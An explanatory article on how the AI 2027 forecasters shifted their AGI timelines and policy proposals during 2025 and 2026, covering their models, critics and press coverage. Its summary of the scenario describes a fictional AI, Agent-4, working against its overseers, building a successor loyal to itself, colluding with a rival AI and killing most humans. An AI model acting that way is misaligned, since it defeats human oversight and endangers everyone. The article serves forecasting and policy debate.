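# How the authors of AI 2027 changed their forecasts and their policy proposals, 2025–2026

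## What did AI 2027 claim, and what did its authors publish afterwards?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, is a forecast in the form of a story. It describes month by month how AI systems might overtake human researchers during 2027, then gives two versions of what might happen next. It reached readers well outside the field, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, and several newspapers took the year in the title for a firm prediction. Over the following eighteen months the group moved its expected dates later and then earlier again. It also expanded its policy proposals, first asking AI companies to be more open and later proposing a treaty between the United States and China.

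Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario in August 2021 that foresaw export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, though the group concedes that scenario also got many things wrong. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the others' material to make it more engaging.

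In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the group wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that tried to follow events all the way through. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, then the period after that, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

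### The story

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a company the group invented so as not to single out a real one. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on building AIs that help with AI research, and the scenario measures their effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress the company makes in one week with AI help. Algorithmic progress here means better training methods rather than more computing power, and the group estimated that it accounted for about half of all progress in AI.

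AI 2027 gives a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than its best engineers. The multiplier only reaches 4, because research also depends on chips for experiments and on judging which experiments are worth running. The AIs then get better at that judgement, and the multiplier rises to 10 in June and 50 in September, when a model named Agent-4 does AI research better than any human.

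The March date is based on a trend that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had reported shortly before. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the AI completes at a given success rate. This horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. If the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 AIs would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person years. The writers then adjusted for their estimate of the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real engineering work. They said they could extrapolate this way only through 2026, because after that AI-accelerated research feeds back into the trend, and they considered those dynamics much less predictable.

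In the scenario, China steals the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of an earlier model, so its leading company is never more than a few months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers also find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee votes six to four on what to do about Agent-4, and the story branches depending on which side wins.

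In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a peace treaty that is actually a deal between the two AIs. In mid-2030, the AI they designed together to replace them kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and researchers soon shut it down. OpenBrain then rebuilds from a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Humans remain in charge in this ending, but power rests with a committee of executives and officials.

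The word "slowdown" can mislead here. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in that branch, about four months later than in the race.

### What the milestones mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and in the story OpenBrain simply announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI. The group needed more precise thresholds for forecasting, and the scenario used four.

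| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
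| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The group first estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next by improving software, then shortened that time by the speed-up AI would provide. For example, if people alone would need five years and AI makes research ten times as fast throughout, the step takes six months. Takeoff is the whole period from full coding automation, or from AGI, to superintelligence. In the race ending, takeoff lasts nine months, counting from the superhuman coder.

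In their later forecasts, Kokotajlo and Lifland use "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. From December 2025, the group's forecasts of coding automation are for the Automated Coder (AC) instead of the superhuman coder. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead, defines the AC as an AI that the leading company values so much that it would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

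The two coding milestones are easy to confuse, but they are defined differently. The older one is based on comparing an AI with the best human coder. The newer one is based on whether a company would keep its engineers or its AIs if it had to give up one or the other. A company might well keep the AIs even if its best engineer still beat them at some things, so a date for one milestone does not translate directly into a date for the other.

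### The most likely year and the median

Most of the confusion about the title comes from mixing up two ways of summarising an uncertain forecast. The modal year is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the thing has happened. When the chances bunch up early and then trail off over decades, the two can lie years apart. Here is an invented forecast of that shape:

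| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031 | 7% | 62% |
| Later or never | 38% | |

No year in this table has a higher probability than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. But this forecaster gives only a 23% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2027. The cumulative probability passes 50% partway through 2030, so 2030 is the median. Spreading four percentage points each from 2029 and 2030 over the 2040s would shift the median to 2031 without changing the mode.

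In a note added to the foreword in November 2025, the group said that 2027 had been its modal (single most likely) year at publication and that its medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the numbers. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began drafting in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 only two months before publication in April 2025, which partly explains the title. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. The two versions of the group's model gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he did not fully trust the model and put that milestone at 2030, with AGI a year later. Forecasters call a figure like his an all-things-considered forecast, meaning the person's own view after adjusting the model's output.

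Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. This overstated the revision, because part of the gap between mode and median already existed when the scenario was published. The AI Futures Project complained about this but admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The scenario's wording may have added to the confusion. A box at the end of its 2026 section describes AIs going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans over the course of 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". In context, the phrase seems to refer to the speed of that progress once it began (the box allows for a pace up to five times slower or faster), but a hurried reader could easily take it as a median date.

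### Did they recommend the slowdown?

The foreword to AI 2027 describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. Just before the story splits into two endings, a box headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation" adds that "we do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". The writers did endorse some choices, such as the vote to slow down rather than race. At the end of the slowdown branch, they wrote that it makes optimistic assumptions about the technical problem of giving AIs the right goals, and that the ending as a whole "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for."

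The slowdown ending was the group's best guess at how people might muddle through and keep control. The group wrote the race ending first, because they found it the most plausible, and then looked for a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen once worked, the reviewer praised the scenario as a whole but thought the race was the only realistic path in it, and found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown.

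*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that readers broadly took the scenario as a recommendation despite its disclaimers, and drew from it a lesson about competition with China more than one about unsafe AI. Its evidence is an interview in which Vance mentioned having read the scenario, and one politician's remark is thin support for a claim about readers in general. Still, the scenario described what the group feared and only hinted at what it wanted, through a link to an op-ed. The group promised to publish its recommendations later and said they "will be quite different from what is depicted here".

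### What they published next

The later work came out in pieces over more than a year, with forecasts and policy interleaved. These are the items that matter most, as they appear on the AI Futures Project's blog:

- **Mid-2025:** *What you can do about AI 2027*, advice for readers who wanted to act on the scenario.
- **October 2025:** *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, on testing a policy by writing out, step by step, a plausible future in which a government adopts it.
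- **December 2025:** *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post.
- **31 December 2025:** the AI Futures Model, a new model of both timelines and takeoff.
- **2 April 2026:** *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with revised forecasts.
- **9 July 2026:** *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's second big scenario.
- **5 August 2026:** *How to pace the US frontier*, tentative proposals for regulating AI companies within the United States.
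- **16 August 2026:** the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, late because Plan A and the domestic proposals had taken up the spring and summer.
- **30 September 2026:** Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, which he posted two days later.

The main publication that followed was the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which took most of the group's time for a year. Its six named authors are the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Halstead, and everyone who wrote *AI 2027* except Alexander. Alexander presented it on his blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), as a wish list and a positive vision rather than another prediction, and the group likewise calls it a recommendation.

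In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, published in 2025, slowing down gained four months. Kokotajlo explained Plan A's four principles in an 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. The first is to gain time by prohibiting the rapid "intelligence explosion" that automated AI research could set off, so that AI improves each year at roughly its historical pace. The second is total research transparency, with AI developers publishing how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, though Kokotajlo treats serving customers as a separate matter. The other two, which also appear in the episode summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, are to spread AI and the power that comes with it widely, and to keep progress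 reversible. On the day of release, Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one.

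## How did the authors' median dates move, and why?

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for AGI later for most of 2025, then began moving them earlier in April 2026. Between the publication of AI 2027 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. In November 2026 the group published an update that again put the automation of AI research in 2027, roughly when it happens in the scenario.

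The AI Futures Project listed most of these dates in January 2026 and gave a reason for nearly every change. The table gives medians for AGI, defined as TED-AI. A year without a month means the middle of that year, as in Lifland's plot of the figures.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
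| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 row is a subtraction. The group reported only that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

Both men's forecasts had moved much more in the past. Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2018 imply a median of around 2070, though this is rough because Lifland inferred it from a probability Kokotajlo had entered on the forecasting site Metaculus for a milestone that might arrive before TED-AI. By December 2022, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, partly because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and to 2035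 by mid-2024. He doesn't remember exactly why he made the last change, but he attributes some of it to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

The group's medians for the Automated Coder (AC) are a separate series and belong in a separate table.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
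| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected about a year between the Automated Coder and AGI, and Lifland expected about three. So they disagreed about both when takeoff would begin and how long it would last.

### The 2025 model and its critic

Kokotajlo credited the move in his median from 2027 to 2028 to an argument called "benchmarks and gaps", which Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. They estimated when AIs would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added the time needed to close the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work. Kokotajlo said the argument probably convinced him only because events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) had already shaped his intuitions.

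Benchmarks and gaps was one of two versions of the model that accompanied AI 2027. The other extended METR's time horizons, and it drew the most detailed criticism. It worked like this:

1. Each forecaster chose the 80% time horizon that would mark a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
2. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, with a first doubling time of about 4.5 months.
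3. It extended the horizon along one of several curves. The forecasters put about 40% on a steady doubling time and about 40% on a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
4. It added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
5. It then shortened the whole period to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

The model ran these steps many times with parameters drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges, which produced a spread of dates.

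In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the model and its code line by line. His main objection was to the superexponential curve, in which the AIs' time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 45. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever horizon the AIs start from.

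A calculation from the model's central values shows how much this matters. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaving out any speed-up from AI, the time to a superhuman coder comes out as follows:

| Required horizon | Doublings needed from 15 minutes | Time with steady doubling | Time on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | About 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
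| 10 years (Lifland) | About 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is about eighty times as demanding as Jurkovic's. That difference delays the superhuman coder by more than two years on the steady curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore largely determines the forecast before the forecaster looks at what current AIs can do. titotal cited a Reddit user who reset the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely date of mid-2026, although the median moved out to 2035.

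titotal accepted that a curve can be a fair approximation for a while even if it eventually breaks down. What he wanted was evidence for this particular curve, and he found the group's reasons weak. One was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, so it counted against the group's conclusion, and Lifland agreed to remove it. Another reason was METR's finding that horizons had doubled faster since 2024. METR itself had warned that this might be a one-time gain from a new kind of training. titotal also objected that the model treated both the 15-minute starting point and the 10% figure as if they were certain.

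Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He disagreed with titotal about method, but accepted some of the points and promised several changes to the write-up. He had already released a revised model that allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure in June. titotal thought the revision dealt with some of his objections but not most of them.

In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", so the critique may account for part of the move but not all.

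### Programmers who got slower

Downlift is a slowdown in someone's work caused by using AI, the opposite of uplift. A 2025 METR study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. This counted against the forecast's assumption that AI was already speeding up its own development. If AI helps only a little or slows people down for now, progress towards full automation depends for longer on what people can do without it.

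Shortly after AI 2027 came out, a reader asked Kokotajlo whether new models and METR's data had changed his median. He replied that he would wait to see what happened over the summer, and that his dates would move earlier if the horizon trend really was accelerating. In August he moved his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose view of the evidence he broadly shared. In November he wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

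### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025, the group replaced its forecasting method with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old one's. Much of the difference arose because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

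This assumption matters so much because the gains accumulate over the whole period. Suppose people working alone would need six years to reach full coding automation. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast on average, the time needed falls to four years. If the average is 1.1, it falls only to about five and a half.

The model measured progress in "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in software. The group related METR's time horizons to effective compute, then judged how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. This gave them a target level of effective compute, and they used the model to estimate when a leading company would reach it, allowing for growth in chips and staff and for AI's help to researchers.

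By November 2025, Lifland's median was 2035, based on the model's early results. In January 2026, he put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the finished model did, and AGI about a year and a half earlier. He put AGI earlier because the model left out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy, which he thought made its takeoff too slow.

Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, only a little later than the date he had given in November, so much of the shift in his forecast had happened before the new model was finished.

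### What the newspapers got wrong

The new model led many news outlets to report in January 2026 that an AI apocalypse had been postponed. The AI Futures Project complained of three errors in the coverage, naming the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post.

- The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror implied that the group had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
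- Every outlet except Inc compared the scenario's modal year with the new model's output when each parameter was at its median. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- Every outlet except Inc implied that the dates on the model's website were Kokotajlo's. The site was using Lifland's parameters by default, and his dates were later.

*Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of the Guardian article, reports that Kokotajlo's team moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. The comparison with 2027 is misleading, though the article does mention that 2027 was the "most likely" estimate and that other members of the team had later dates in mind.

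The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and it switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. It maintained, however, that it had always stated on the page whose parameters were being used. Only one of the publications it wrote to replied, and that one denied that anything was wrong with its article.

The complaint about the press is fair, but the dates had moved by years, and critics were entitled to say so. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo's post on X, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. That slightly overstated Kokotajlo's view, since a median of 2030 implies a roughly even chance. Marcus went further by declaring that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January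 2029. A forecaster whose median is 2030 can still think there is a substantial chance of AGI before then.

### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

Within three months the group had reversed course. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave four reasons for moving the Automated Coder forecast about a year and a half earlier.

Three of the reasons concerned METR's data. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and it had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

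The fourth reason applied only to Kokotajlo. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The faster doubling time probably mattered more than the lower requirement. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. If ten doublings remained, shortening each from 5.5 months to 4 would bring the date forward by fifteen months. These rough figures only indicate relative size, because the model does not hold the doubling time constant. Lifland's date also moved by about a year and a half, without the cut in the requirement, which suggests that METR's data alone would have moved Kokotajlo's date substantially.

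The cut is still the weakest of the four reasons. Nobody has observed what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and in 2025 the estimates of what a superhuman coder would need ranged from a month and a half to ten years. Kokotajlo used a general impression of one AI system to change a number that the model depends on.

He also cited evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies whom the group respected still had earlier forecasts than the group did. Kokotajlo gave their view a little weight and noted that many other researchers expected automation later.

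### Grading the scenario

The April forecast also drew on the group's review of its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated a pace for each measurable one. A pace of 1 meant that events were moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 meant half as fast.

In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the 65% pace continued, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to come later than that, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

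The headline figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gave between 58% and 66%, while taking them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the grouped figures. In July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%.

Faster progress explains only part of the rise from 65%. For the August figures, the group dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping software research when the scenario began. The lower estimate made the scenario's starting point look too high and reduced the pace on one measure.

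The August review covered the scenario's story as well as its numerical predictions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought the account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They thought the account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government pulls the country's AI projects together and puts great effort into acquiring chips, but they saw no sign of this. They judged the scenario about right on how far Chinese models trailed American ones but wrong on how well American companies would have secured their systems by then. Their largest error among the measured predictions was on public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

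One of Kokotajlo's forecasting methods is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are following it, and then stretch or compress the rest of its timeline to match the pace so far. At 75% of AI 2027's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

This method assumes that the scenario got the shape of the path right. The path is steepest where AI speeds up AI research, and most of that still lay ahead when the group did its grading. Being three-quarters of the way along the gentle part is little evidence about whether the steep part exists. The group also graded its own predictions, though it published them individually so that others could check them.

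### The uplift and revenue methods

By August the group had become less confident in using time horizons to forecast the Automated Coder. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two "huge weaknesses" of this method. The first is that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards, and the forecast depends heavily on this. titotal had made much the same complaint about the 2025 model.

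The group added two other methods, and each author chose weights for combining all three. The method they trusted most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1. The simple version assumes this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

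Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in late spring 2028.

The first of those three numbers is the hardest to pin down. A newer METR study had by then found a small gain from AI tools, a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Engineers at Anthropic, surveyed in April 2026, reported an average of 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as something like a lower bound. If the true figure were that low and his other numbers stayed the same, the same calculation would give the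 spring of 2030.

The group estimated the doubling time from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling time of roughly two months, which the group lengthened to about 3.5 because Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had recently released, was ahead of the company's long-run trend. The group acknowledged that employees may well overrate the help they get, but a constant exaggeration would affect the growth rate less than the level. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed that growth was slower.

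The full model follows the same idea, but it lets the doubling time shorten as AIs take over a larger share of coding tasks. It also calculates how much uplift an Automated Coder implies, which is 32 in the typical run rather than 20.

The second new method is based on revenue. The group compared the leading AI developer's revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, and found that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The group extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. It expected revenue growth to slow, and its central estimate of the current rate was five to seven times a year instead of ten. The authors acknowledged that the method ignores profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers, both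 of which also affect revenue.

None of this moved the dates much. The forecasts for the Automated Coder moved slightly earlier, and the authors felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same answer, even though he had guessed the parameters without working out what answers they would give. He moved his date one more month earlier to account for the scenario's pace.

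It is less clear how much weight that agreement deserves. One person chose the inputs to all three methods, and the group conceded that its members might have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. He also kept his date later than the model's, to allow for errors in the model and the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress. Halstead, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

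In August, the model also began to allow for the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also decided that its forecasts would now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some authors had assumed there would be none. The older medians are therefore not strictly comparable with the newer ones, and a successful policy to slow AI down would not make the newer forecasts wrong.

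### The November 2026 update

In October, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's account of an interview, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. The group made a much larger change a few weeks later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, released on 10 November, that the intelligence explosion now looked likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

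The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. That figure is not directly comparable to the multiplier in AI 2027, which covered only algorithms rather than progress of all kinds. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

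The November forecasts are mainly for a third milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which comes after the Automated Coder and before AGI. The group describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's median for SAR had been the end of 2028, and Lifland's had been around 2030. By November, all six authors expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development.

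The update gives a range of probabilities for AGI instead of new medians. The authors' estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. So at least one of them now has a median for AGI before the end of 2027, earlier than either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's was when AI 2027 came out.

They reached the SAR date in several ways:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
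|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
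| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps only those of the model's thousands of simulated futures that fit METR's estimate. The model had given this small set a low probability, which makes it an odd basis for a central forecast. The authors tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main result. The same post called for an industry-wide pause.

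Much of this evidence traces back to Anthropic. The economics blog Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR relied on non-public data and on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so outsiders must take a good deal on trust. Several of the group's other methods also start from figures that Anthropic or its staff supplied, so agreement between the methods is weaker support than the length of the table suggests.

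Evidence from other companies looks less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. He found that the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. He made little use of data from Anthropic, which had not published equally detailed figures. AI could be helping one company much more than another, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's. But they are a reason to doubt that results on tidy test tasks carry over to ordinary research work.

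The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but doubted its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought that forecasters who changed their estimates so much because of one report should have changed them months earlier, when the companies themselves were describing how fast they were progressing.

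Karthik Tadepalli's objection bears most directly on the AGI dates. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but then grew less comfortable with that position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the METR report is evidence only about AI automating AI research. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that this could happen soon, but they doubt that it would soon lead to AGI, because an AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields that it can only gather slowly. The AI Futures Model treats AGI as a later milestone in the same progression, so faster AI research automatically brings AGI closer. METR's findings can't settle whether that assumption is right, and the group's 35% to 65% depends on it.

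## How did the authors say policy should be chosen when the date is uncertain?

In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035, yet their group was preparing a single set of recommendations for governments. The group didn't publish a full agenda until Plan A in July 2026, but in posts and interviews during 2025 its members explained how they thought people should choose policies without knowing when AGI would arrive. They told readers to move quickly without relying on AGI arriving in a particular year. They looked for measures that would help in many futures, and they asked anyone with a plan to write out a story in which it worked. They did not tie any recommendation to a median date in these texts.

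### Urgency without certainty

Lifland took this position within weeks of the scenario's release. In Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), a Lawfare podcast of 15 April, he hoped listeners would accept that something as strange as the scenario could happen, "maybe on this timescale, maybe on a longer timescale", or even sooner. He wanted governments to spend more on understanding AI and preparing for emergencies. He also mentioned transparency proposals that Kokotajlo had written with the policy analyst Dean Ball, who disagreed with the group about how fast AI would take off.

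The first piece of advice in the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* was to "act with urgency but not certainty". The group wrote that humanity might have only two years before its fate was sealed, but that group members' median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2032. In a footnote, one member, probably Lifland, gave a median of roughly 2032 and a 15–20% chance of AGI by 2027. The post was out by July 2025, when 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, linked to it in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025).

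The two halves of the advice are compatible because someone can think AGI probably won't arrive before the 2030s and still see about a one-in-six chance that it comes within two years. That chance is high given that everyone could die.

Because the date was uncertain, the group also advised people who could not help immediately to consider preparing to contribute if AGI arrived after 2027. It asked readers not to treat urgency as a reason to take extreme, uncooperative actions or do anything that seemed very bad by common-sense ethics. In a question-and-answer session on Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked why people who believed the forecast were not backing a terrorist group. Another participant replied that high stakes were a reason to think clearly and choose something "robustly beneficial", even if it felt unsatisfying.

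### Six conditions of a prepared world

The group described a world that could cope with an intelligence explosion, but did not draft laws. It listed six conditions, which it called some of its top priorities rather than a complete list. They are the best baseline for judging its later proposals.

| Condition | What the group described | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| An informed public and government | People understand that AGI might arrive soon, companies disclose what their internal AIs can do, and governments have invested tens of billions in preparing | In advance |
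| Government monitoring of automated research | Agencies and nonprofits regularly interview top researchers, and companies report how much AI is speeding up their work | As companies automate AI research |
| Safety cases | Companies publish detailed arguments that their AIs will not cause a catastrophe, and outsiders examine them closely | Before companies develop or deploy better AIs |
| Alignment research | Well-funded teams inside and outside the companies work on controlling AIs' goals | No starting point given |
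| Safeguards against a seizure of power | Monitors log every query a chief executive or president makes to the AIs, and testers look for ways to use the AIs in a coup | Once someone could use aligned AGIs to seize power |
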